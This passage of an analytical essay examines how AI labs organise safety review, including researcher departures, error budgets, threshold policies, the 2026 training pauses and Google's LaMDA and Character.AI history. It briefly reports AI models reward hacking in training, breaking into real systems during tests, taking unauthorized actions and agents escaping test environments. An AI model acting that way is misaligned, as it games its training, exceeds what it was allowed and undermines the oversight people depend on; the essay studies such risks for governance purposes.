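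One common explanation is that devil's advocates don't try hard. Business Standard's *Book Extract* argues that they have little to gain from pressing an unpopular case, so they often give way. Adversarial review deals with this by judging reviewers on the problems they find. But lack of effort can't explain the compensation experiment, where the arguments were identical, so the listeners must have treated them differently. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". Builders might dismiss a reviewer in the same way if they think objecting is just part of the job, and a bonus for objecting could make this worse.

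A devil's advocate may still be better than no objector. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups with a devil's advocate performed better than groups that relied on expert advice without conflict. Collins calls the evidence on devil's advocates mixed in *Improving deliberation*. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, since an assigned objector can be worse than a sincere one but better than none.

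Safety reviewers also differ from the people in these experiments because they have technical expertise and can bring test results as well as arguments. If a reviewer shows that a model can break into a hospital's computers, it hardly matters whether the reviewer was worried beforehand. Sincerity probably matters more when everyone has seen the same results but disagrees about what they mean.

That is a reason to hire reviewers who are actually concerned about the risks, so long as they can still change their minds. Nemeth also says that a lone dissenter can free others to disagree even when the dissenter is wrong, so a sincere reviewer might encourage a builder who has doubts to speak up. But sincere reviewers are more likely to resign if managers keep ignoring them, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI.

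### Builders the lab may not miss, and builders it may gain

A reviewer whose objections are right can still drive a researcher to a rival lab. Some defenders of adversarial review reply that a cautious lab is better off without people who would leave because of it. Someone who resents safety checks may look for ways around them or keep pressing managers to weaken them.

The departure of these builders could easily benefit the lab without benefiting the world. The world gains only if they would do more harm by staying than by moving. In the earlier example with two labs of 100 researchers each, every departure from the cautious lab adds 1.3 units of harm. Suppose a group of unhappy builders would, if they stayed, persuade managers to loosen review, raising harm per researcher at the cautious lab from 0.7 to 0.8. That would add 10 units. If the group has seven members, their departure adds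 9.1 units, so the world is slightly better off if they leave. With eight members, their departure adds 10.4 units, which is more harm than they would do by staying.

The reply also holds only if review drives out careless people, not just impatient ones. A careful builder might leave because reviewers take three weeks to answer an email, and the lab would then lose a good employee without becoming safer. A lab also shouldn't want to lose everyone who argues with its reviewers. In Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, somebody has to make the case for release, and a lab where nobody did would start to miss evidence for it.

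Defenders can also reply that visible checks attract people, since some capable researchers may work on powerful models only at a lab they trust to stop when it should. Anthropic's success in hiring from its rivals fits this, although pay and the quality of its models could also explain it.

Whether these recruits make up for the departures depends partly on where they come from. In the two-lab example, a builder who moves from the fast lab to the cautious one removes 1.3 units of harm and offsets one departure. A builder who would otherwise have stayed out of AI adds 0.7 units, because even work at the cautious lab does some harm. The recruits also have to be roughly as productive as the people who left.

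Applicants also need to see a lab's safety checks. Google DeepMind doesn't name the people who accept the remaining risk before a release, so a cautious applicant would struggle to judge its safety review from outside.

This reply may apply more to reviewers than to builders. In Dur and Swank's model, advisers who care about the outcome don't need full payment for their effort, because they benefit from a better decision. A lab known for taking review seriously might therefore hire committed reviewers for fairly low pay, but it would still have to replace the builders who left.

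## The case for review in which builders and reviewers share a limit

Both arguments so far assume that builders want to release a model and reviewers want to hold it back. A third position is that this conflict depends on how a lab designs its review. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, made an early version of this argument to 80,000 Hours in 2024. He said Anthropic's threshold policy put safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams", because missing safeguards could block a release and lose Anthropic users and revenue, just as a missing product would.

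A shared limit gives builders a reason to help reviewers. A builder who hopes to ship in June gains little by arguing in April that safeguards are a waste of time, and might do better to lend the reviewers two engineers. The reviewers have to deliver results too. Joseph liked that only success counted under the policy, not money spent or effort.

Joseph also thought a threshold was easier to agree on than a general call for caution. The many people who doubt that models will ever be capable of causing a catastrophe can still accept precautions that apply only if tests show a particular dangerous ability, since they expect the tests to come back negative. In the departure argument, these doubters are the first to leave, so their agreement matters a lot. It may not last after a positive test, though, if builders accepted a pause only because they thought it would never happen.

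### Google's error budget

Google has long used a similar arrangement to settle a smaller disagreement between its developers, who want to release new features often, and its reliability engineers, who want the service to stay up. These goals conflict because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*. Some software companies send each change to an approval board. Google's teams instead agree in advance on how much failure they will tolerate, an amount they call the error budget.

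The business side first sets a target for how much of the time the service must work, and the error budget is whatever is left over. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure, and a target of 99.99% allows 4.3 minutes. Teams can also count requests. With a 99.9% target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail on 1,000 of them. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) compares this to a household budget, which people are free to spend as long as they don't overspend.

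Suppose a bad release takes the service down for 15 minutes on day 3, and another does so for 20 minutes on day 10. The developers have 8.2 minutes of allowed downtime left and can keep releasing. On day 18, a third release causes a 12-minute outage, which puts them 3.8 minutes over the limit. They now stop all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes, and work on reliability.

How long the freeze lasts depends on how the team counts. If the budget resets every 30 days, releases start again on day 31 with a full 43.2 minutes. Google Cloud (2018) is wary of this method because a team that exceeds its budget on day 1 can't release for the rest of the month, while one that exceeds it on day 28 may lose no release time. The team can instead use a rolling 30-day window. In the example, the first 15 minutes drop out of the count on day 33, and the developers resume releases with 11.2 minutes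 left.

A shared error budget gives developers their own reason to be careful. If they try a new feature on 1% of users first, a fault uses about a hundredth as much of the budget as it would in a full release. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* recommends small trials and gradual rollouts as a way to launch faster. Reliability engineers have no grounds for blocking a release while budget remains.

GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* quotes Google's description of an error budget as a "clear, objective metric". Developers have watched the number fall for weeks by the time releases stop, and they can check it themselves. They may still be annoyed, but they have less reason to blame a colleague.

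### Why a lab can't budget for a catastrophe

An error budget works because outages are common, brief and fairly harmless. The failures that AI reviewers worry about most are none of these.

A lab can't measure how often a very rare failure happens by waiting for it. Suppose a lab wants to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 per release. If p is the true chance per release, the probability of seeing no catastrophe in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, that probability falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A lab that released ten models a year would need about 300 years of releases without a catastrophe to be reasonably confident it had met its target.

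The budget also refills, because an outage no longer counts after 30 days, and by then most users have forgotten it. But a lab can't recall stolen model weights, or instructions for a biological weapon that thousands of people have read, so a rule that stops releases only after the limit is reached would come too late.

A company whose service keeps failing loses customers, so it bears much of the harm itself and has some reason to choose a sensible reliability target. An AI lab has less of this incentive when the risk is an engineered pandemic, because most of the victims would be strangers to the lab.

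Labs could instead count near misses, such as a model's attempts to escape from a test environment, which are frequent enough to count. But nobody knows how many near misses correspond to one disaster, and a team that loses its right to release after the tenth report has a reason not to file that report. Threshold policies avoid some of these problems by testing what a model can do before any harm occurs. However, they don't provide a simple number, because staff have to judge whether a test result means that a model is dangerous.

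### Rules that both sides can accept

Labs can still copy Google's practice of settling the rules before anyone knows whose project will suffer, starting by fixing the test criteria before the result comes in. The criteria have to cover how staff run the test as well as what score matters. Suppose a lab sets its limit at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 44% of them with one attempt at each and 57% with three. If staff choose the number of attempts afterwards, they are also choosing whether the model exceeds the limit.

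Deadlines for reviewers deal with the complaint about endless waiting, but they cost money, because a lab that wants quick answers has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle. In the simplest model of a queue, with work arriving at random, the average wait is b/(1 − b) times the length of an average review, where b is the share of time reviewers are busy. If reviews take a week on average, builders wait an average of one week for a review to start when the reviewers are busy half the time, and nine weeks when they are busy 90% of the time.

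The review also needs a rule for what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. Builders can get approval by handing over their evidence late if silence counts as approval, while reviewers can block a project by doing nothing if silence stops it. One solution is to start the review period only once the evidence is complete, and to let reviewers extend it once if they give a written reason.

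Reviewers who start early waste less of the builders' work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing the task. Anthropic didn't detect it in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training. In February 2026 it noticed similar signs in a later model, Mythos Preview, and went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training. Builders can forgive that much more easily than having a finished model sit unused for three months.

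The "same pressure" argument is most dangerous when applied to pay. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a June launch will probably add as little as the risk managers with traders' incentives in Landier and colleagues' model. A lab could keep the shared limit but pay reviewers the same whether or not the model ships, and have them report to somebody outside the project.

Some disagreements will remain. A lab can ask reviewers for written objections and keep them on file, so that a later auditor can see who was right. It can also name one executive who may overrule the reviewers but must write down why. Under Google's example policy, disputes over the error budget go to the chief technology officer. Builders then know whom to appeal to, and the executive knows that a bad decision will be easy to trace.

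None of these choices requires a lab to accept more risk, and together they address most of what a reasonable builder might resent about review, though a builder who thinks the risks are imaginary will still object to the limit.

### The critique that Anthropic published with its own report

Anthropic has tried written dissent. In October 2025, it finalised a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which had not written the report, then reviewed it. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk by the team's leader, links this work to an internal review mandate that Anthropic had added to its threshold policy.

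The reviewers had all the information the report's writers had. They checked the facts, redid much of the analysis and wrote what was essentially a critique, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the people behind the report. They disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR wrote a second review from outside the company, after interviewing key employees and reading the uncensored report and a draft of the internal critique.

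Anthropic published all three documents together. The report's writers largely agreed with the reviews but said they did "not endorse every concern" in them, and thought more time might have settled some of the disputes. They published anyway, which made the reviewers' objections public without the writers having to wait for everyone to agree.

But this was an easy case, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold, so no release depended on the report, and both sets of reviewers agreed with its main finding. A harder case came in February 2026, when Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

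Objections like this can embarrass a company, but they may come too late to change a release. In the documentation for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it would publish a separate report on the risk of sabotage shortly after the launch. Technical staff and the stress-testing team could read the full text, but the public had no chance to object before the model was released.

### Auditors who work inside the lab

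Outside reviewers can also work alongside a lab's staff. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's employees. The reviewers would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

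According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR started in October with access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

Anthropic could still remove confidential details from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was able to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR for much of the argument. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and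 whether its findings depended on them.

Like internal auditors, these evaluators don't delay releases, so builders have little reason to resent them. The evaluators also have no reason to hope that a model passes. But Anthropic invited them. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report but hadn't.

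### When everyone wants the model to pass

Shared pressure has a drawback. Under adversarial review, at least one person gains from showing that a model is dangerous. But if builders and reviewers both lose when a model crosses the threshold, they may all be a little too willing to find that it hasn't. If that finding becomes hard to defend, they can change the threshold. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Joseph, raised both possibilities in 2024, saying that the tests might be too poor to show what a model could do and that companies might drop their policies.

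Anthropic has reduced the first temptation in one area. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold that required one. Staff therefore save no work by deciding that a model falls just short of the threshold.

The second temptation is harder to remove while a company writes its own rules. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that its stronger security standard, ASL-3, no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. The standard had previously excluded only those working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Perhaps no AI company could have met the earlier version, but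 critics of shared limits expect companies to loosen a limit shortly before it takes effect, as Anthropic did.

In the February 2026 rewrite, which went much further, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and improve the rest. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was blunter, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

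Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky cares a great deal about catastrophic risk, so pressure from builders doesn't fully explain the change. It is still a problem for the third position, because the strict limit was supposed to bring builders and reviewers together, and people on the safety side also came to want it removed.

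Under the new policy, Anthropic has to publish an argument that its risks are acceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also decides what counts as a good argument. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had nearly always described the old policy as an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

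Google's teams can change their targets too, but customers notice when a website keeps failing. Outsiders have no similar way to notice that a lab has lowered a safety threshold, unless they read the policy's change log. Wiblin concluded that threshold policies were a solid step forward but would eventually need to become law and be run by outside bodies.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their work in 2026. The table is based on each company's August account and, for the two most recent cases, on Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, and Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

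| Lab and time | What stopped | Reason | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks, for about a month | Too many new tasks to check properly | Every repaired task had to pass a new check |
| Anthropic, spring | Most new product features | Growing exposure to attacks | Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks, for several weeks | Models had broken into real systems during tests | New monitoring, and manual review of some tasks |
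| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run indefinitely | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Safer research environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, for a second time | AI agents had escaped a test environment again | Further security improvements |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No specific incident | Better security and alignment |

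Anthropic's spring effort is the closest to what Joseph described. The security team led it, and it took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily moved from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards. Nobody could go back until their team had met strict criteria, so builders who wanted to return had a strong reason to finish the security work quickly. Most teams had finished by early summer.

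However, the criteria didn't cover everything. Anthropic admitted that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran on its behalf, and the incidents it disclosed in July happened during evaluations of that kind. People working towards a list of criteria have little reason to look for problems that aren't on it, whereas adversarial reviewers have the job of finding them.

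The April freeze also went partly as planned. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the training tasks in use for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating, and the staff who had built those tasks got time to fix them. But Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The reviewers may have felt pressure to keep training on schedule, or they may have had too much work, since tasks had been arriving faster than anyone could vet them.

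OpenAI's behaviour in August is better evidence for the third position. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra and slowed the model down. OpenAI could have waited for firmer evidence, so its decision counts against the idea that shared pressure always leads staff to conclude that a model is below the threshold. In September it rated Astra Critical, even though this brought its strictest requirements into force for its most valuable new product.

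OpenAI was also rewriting those requirements at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the new version to Astra nearing the threshold, and put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. It may be sensible for a company to rewrite its rules when it first meets a danger it had only imagined, but if it does so while its own model is under review, it will find it hard to prove that it didn't tailor the rules to the model.

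The Hugging Face attack had also surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), so the slowdown was partly a response to an accident that no test had predicted. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that smaller training runs continued throughout. Agents escaped again in September, which showed that OpenAI's improvements had not been enough. Builders will appreciate knowing when a two-week pause will end, but the safeguards may not be ready by then.

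Most of these pauses followed an incident, a backlog or a decision by executives. Only OpenAI's August slowdown has a documented link to a threshold. There may have been other pauses, because companies choose when to disclose them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that Anthropic described its summer pauses only after they had begun.

The November delay shows how much still depends on the people in charge. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A builder can't check whether Anthropic's leaders are satisfied the way a Google developer can check the minutes left in a budget. Anthropic did add one rule that is much easier to check, a 14-day wait before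 it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, during the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to work such as alignment. According to the departure argument, these are the builders who will leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects caution to help with hiring, and says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. As a chief executive, Amodei has obvious reasons to say this. If the departure argument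 is right, an unusual number of the reassigned employees should be working at faster labs by the end of 2027.

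## Google's blocked chatbot and the researchers who left

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in late 2021, after executives had repeatedly refused to release the chatbot the two men were working on. They founded a startup, Character.AI, which released its own chatbots the following year. This is the best-documented example supporting the argument that safety review drives researchers to less cautious labs, although much of the reporting relies on unnamed employees.

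### How Google reviewed its AI projects

Google once had a contract to help the US Department of Defense identify drone targets. It dropped the project after employees protested, and in 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven principles for its work on AI. One was that AI should be "built and tested for safety". Jen Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team the same year to put the principles into practice.

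Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, divides a review into four steps. The first is intake, when any team can ask for advice and reviewers look through upcoming research papers and product ideas. In the analysis step, reviewers weigh a project's likely benefits and harms, consult specialists in areas such as privacy and security, and apply earlier decisions as precedents. They then decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the decision could affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it instead. Finally, reviewers recommend tests and adjustments, such as checking a model for unfair bias.

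The council had over a dozen top executives and engineers, according to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), Euronews' reprint of a Reuters report. In 2020 the council held back new emotion-reading services, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. That October, a separate committee at Google Cloud voted unanimously against helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to, although Google thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year.

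Two Google employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. The exceptions included research papers, Google Cloud's work and sensitive areas such as products for children.

It's debatable whether this was adversarial review. Reviewers gave advice and suggested fixes, and there is no public sign that Google judged them on how many projects they stopped. But Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that people doing ethical AI work were "literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready".

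### What the researchers asked for

De Freitas started the chatbot, then called Meena, as a side project while working as an engineer on YouTube. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations. (Adiwardana is another of De Freitas's surnames.) Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They judged specificity because a chatbot can make sense by answering "I don't know" to everything. Meena averaged 79% on the two questions, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested.

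Google announced Meena in January 2020 but didn't let anyone outside the company try it. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) attributed this to the difficulty of making the model safe and unbiased, and said Google might share it with researchers in the coming months. De Freitas had therefore put his name to the argument for waiting, though he may only have been giving the company's position.

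The fullest account of what happened next is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a 2023 Wall Street Journal article. Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release, like that of OpenAI's GPT-2 model, which went to researchers first. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. A Google spokesman was vaguer, saying the chatbot had been through many reviews and wasn't released more widely for various reasons.

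Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer design behind today's language models, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, reported that the largest version had 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about 50 times as many as Meena. They also devised a safety measure based on Google's AI Principles and trained LaMDA to filter out replies that failed it. This helped a great deal, but in the team's own tests LaMDA still scored below people on safety and on backing up its factual claims, which gave executives some reason to hesitate.

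From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer also looked for ways to put the chatbot into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't agree to a public demo, Fox Business reported. Google instead showed the public two prerecorded conversations at its conference in May 2021, in which LaMDA pretended to be Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

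When the two researchers began preparing to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but didn't promise to release it. They left anyway, and Shazeer later said in a video interview that they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

### Character.AI and the lawsuits

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters, such as Socrates or a psychologist. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, earlier that year. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that a chatbot on the platform had engaged him in sexual role-play, and that the platform had no way of alerting an adult when he wrote about suicide. She said the company had marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over. She quoted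 Shazeer as saying on a podcast that he had wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can".

These are a plaintiff's allegations and have not been tested at trial. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge accepted for now that Google might have contributed substantially to Character.AI, because Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google when it developed the underlying technology. According to Futurism, Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

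Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. The filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to reopen it or finalise the settlement (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

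If Garcia's account is right, the case closely fits the departure argument. A cautious company held a chatbot back, and its builders left and offered a similar one to children with few safeguards. The case is in one respect worse than the earlier two-lab example, because Shazeer and De Freitas created a new fast lab instead of joining an existing one. Google also ended up in court despite its caution.

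It is much harder to say how much harm their departure added. Nolan reported that families have brought similar cases against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. The company released ChatGPT while Shazeer and De Freitas were running Character.AI, so teenagers would have had chatbots to confide in even if both men had stayed at Google. Character.AI's role-playing characters may have carried extra risks, but nobody has measured them.

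### Back to Google, then to OpenAI

In August 2024, Google rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed some of Character.AI's technology to Google. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini and De Freitas a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Most of their employees had to stay behind. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes the interim chief executive taking questions from about 100 of them at a staff retreat a few days later.

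The deal set an awkward precedent for any lab that wants to say no to its best researchers, because two researchers had left Google over a blocked release, launched their own product, and returned to senior jobs. But Google regained their skills within three years, whereas people who argue that safety review drives researchers away usually assume the loss is permanent.

In June 2026, Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI. His public statement, quoted in Calcalist's *Two years after a $2.7 billion return to Google*, thanked his colleagues but gave no reason. Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, blames Google's bureaucracy. It argues that his new chatbot products still needed months of approvals from several departments, and that he also clashed with Google's rules on what employees could write internally.

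Huxiu may be right, but other reasons are plausible too. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and joining a company before it does so can be very profitable. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by August, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. Shazeer's new job is research into how to build models, according to Chang's *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (2026), so it isn't obvious that he went to OpenAI to launch products.

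OpenAI is also a poor example of a lab less cautious than Google. It publishes more than Google about who reviews its models, and it paused some of its training two months after Shazeer's move. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, known for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic the same week as Shazeer. Anthropic's published safety rules are more detailed than Google's, so Jumper's move doesn't fit the departure argument either.

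### What ChatGPT did to Google's review

According to the departure argument, managers relax review because they fear losing builders. Pichai had a clear chance to do so in 2021 but didn't, even for two researchers he had personally asked to stay.

Google did give the public limited access to LaMDA in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its AI Test Kitchen app offered small groups of users a few guided demos, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. Google (2022) said outside feedback was the most helpful next step in improving the model.

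Google made much larger changes after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red". An internal presentation seen by The New York Times described a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who checked AI for fairness and ethics to approve projects more quickly. Google also planned to let development teams conduct some of their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant accepting more risk.

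Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, took the same message to the executives on the review council. Gennai told her staff that he had called AI releases "the company priority" and asked for any concerns so that everyone could "get in line". Some of the executives replied that they would maintain their safety standards. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, draws on a recording of Gennai's remarks.

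Google also scored products on several measures before release and required them to reach 100% on child safety. Numerical limits are easy to check and might let builders and reviewers agree in advance, but a company can easily lower them. In December, Gennai told her team that a product might not need 99% on fairness and that 80 or 85% could be enough, according to Insurance Journal.

Google's next chatbot, Bard, was the first big test of the faster process. One employee who tried it before launch reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly have caused a crash. In March 2023, two members of Gennai's team recommended blocking the release in a risk assessment.

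Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai had removed the recommendation from that assessment and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the assessment. She also said the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that she had then passed the analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, who chose a limited launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

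Even if Gennai's version is correct, two reviewers who thought Bard should not launch had no say in whether it did. Bloomberg's sources said Google had told staff like them not to get in the way of its new AI tools or try to kill the projects. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

Google soon restructured the review team too. Gennai left her post in January 2024, according to a Wired extract on OODA Loop. Her team had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before, including one of Bard. Google moved 90% of the team to its trust and safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, and said the work would continue in a stronger form.

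In April 2024, Pichai moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to where the models are built, as he explained in Google's *Building for our AI future*. Google reversed that approach in 2026, when it transferred 90 risk specialists out of DeepMind. Some of them asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The specialists' work includes studying how chatbots affect users psychologically, which is the kind of harm at issue in the Character.AI lawsuits. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them shape safety across its products.

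Google had a strong chatbot before Shazeer and De Freitas left and chose not to release it. This weakens the argument that losing them helped put Google behind, so that it later had to rush. A competitor's product led Google to change its review a lot within weeks, while the two researchers' departure had changed little about it.

Looser review doesn't seem to have solved Google's staffing problems either, since the company lost several top researchers to rivals in 2026. Axios reported that other employees said publicly they had resigned over an April deal to let the Pentagon use Google's technology, so some people left because they thought Google was too permissive.

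### Did review cause the departure?

Google's refusal to release the chatbot was very probably a major reason Shazeer and De Freitas left. They told colleagues it frustrated them, Shazeer more or less confirmed this in public, and they set about launching a similar product as soon as they could.

It is less clear that reviewers were responsible for the refusal. Fox Business attributes the decisions to executives and doesn't mention anyone assigned to object to the project. Under Google's process, a chatbot that might be used in several products would presumably have gone to the senior council, but no public account confirms this.

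Google's executives had their own reasons to be careful. Current and former employees said the executives worried about the company's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Executives who remembered that might well have refused a public demo even if Google had employed no reviewers.

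Publicity seems to have mattered later too. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that the chatbot was sentient. Lemoine said Google dropped the idea when his claim began causing controversy inside the company, not when a reviewer found a danger. He isn't a neutral witness, because Google dismissed his concerns and later fired him.

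The founders may also have wanted their own company whether or not Google released the chatbot. De Freitas had dreamed since childhood of building computers that could hold a convincing conversation, and a startup would let him spend nearly all his time on that. Founders also own part of what they build. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to form a startup with three colleagues, apparently without any dispute over a blocked product. So even if Google had been more permissive, Shazeer and De Freitas might still have left a year or two later.

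Google also lost researchers who wanted more caution after disputes over its reviews. In 2020, it blocked a paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. Both were out of the company within months. Gebru said Google had fired her, which Google denied, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct. Their manager, Samy Bengio, and several other researchers later left for competitors, Insurance Journal reported. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who had warned that large models were a privacy risk, resigned in 2023 and complained of "research censorship". These disputes were over publication review, not releases, but they make it hard to argue that Google's caution in those years mainly drove away less cautious researchers.

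### If Google had released the chatbot in 2020

The smallest concession would have been to let outside researchers use Meena, as Google had said it might. They could have found problems that Google's staff had missed, with little danger to the public. This access probably wouldn't have satisfied De Freitas and Shazeer for long, since they went on to ask for much more.

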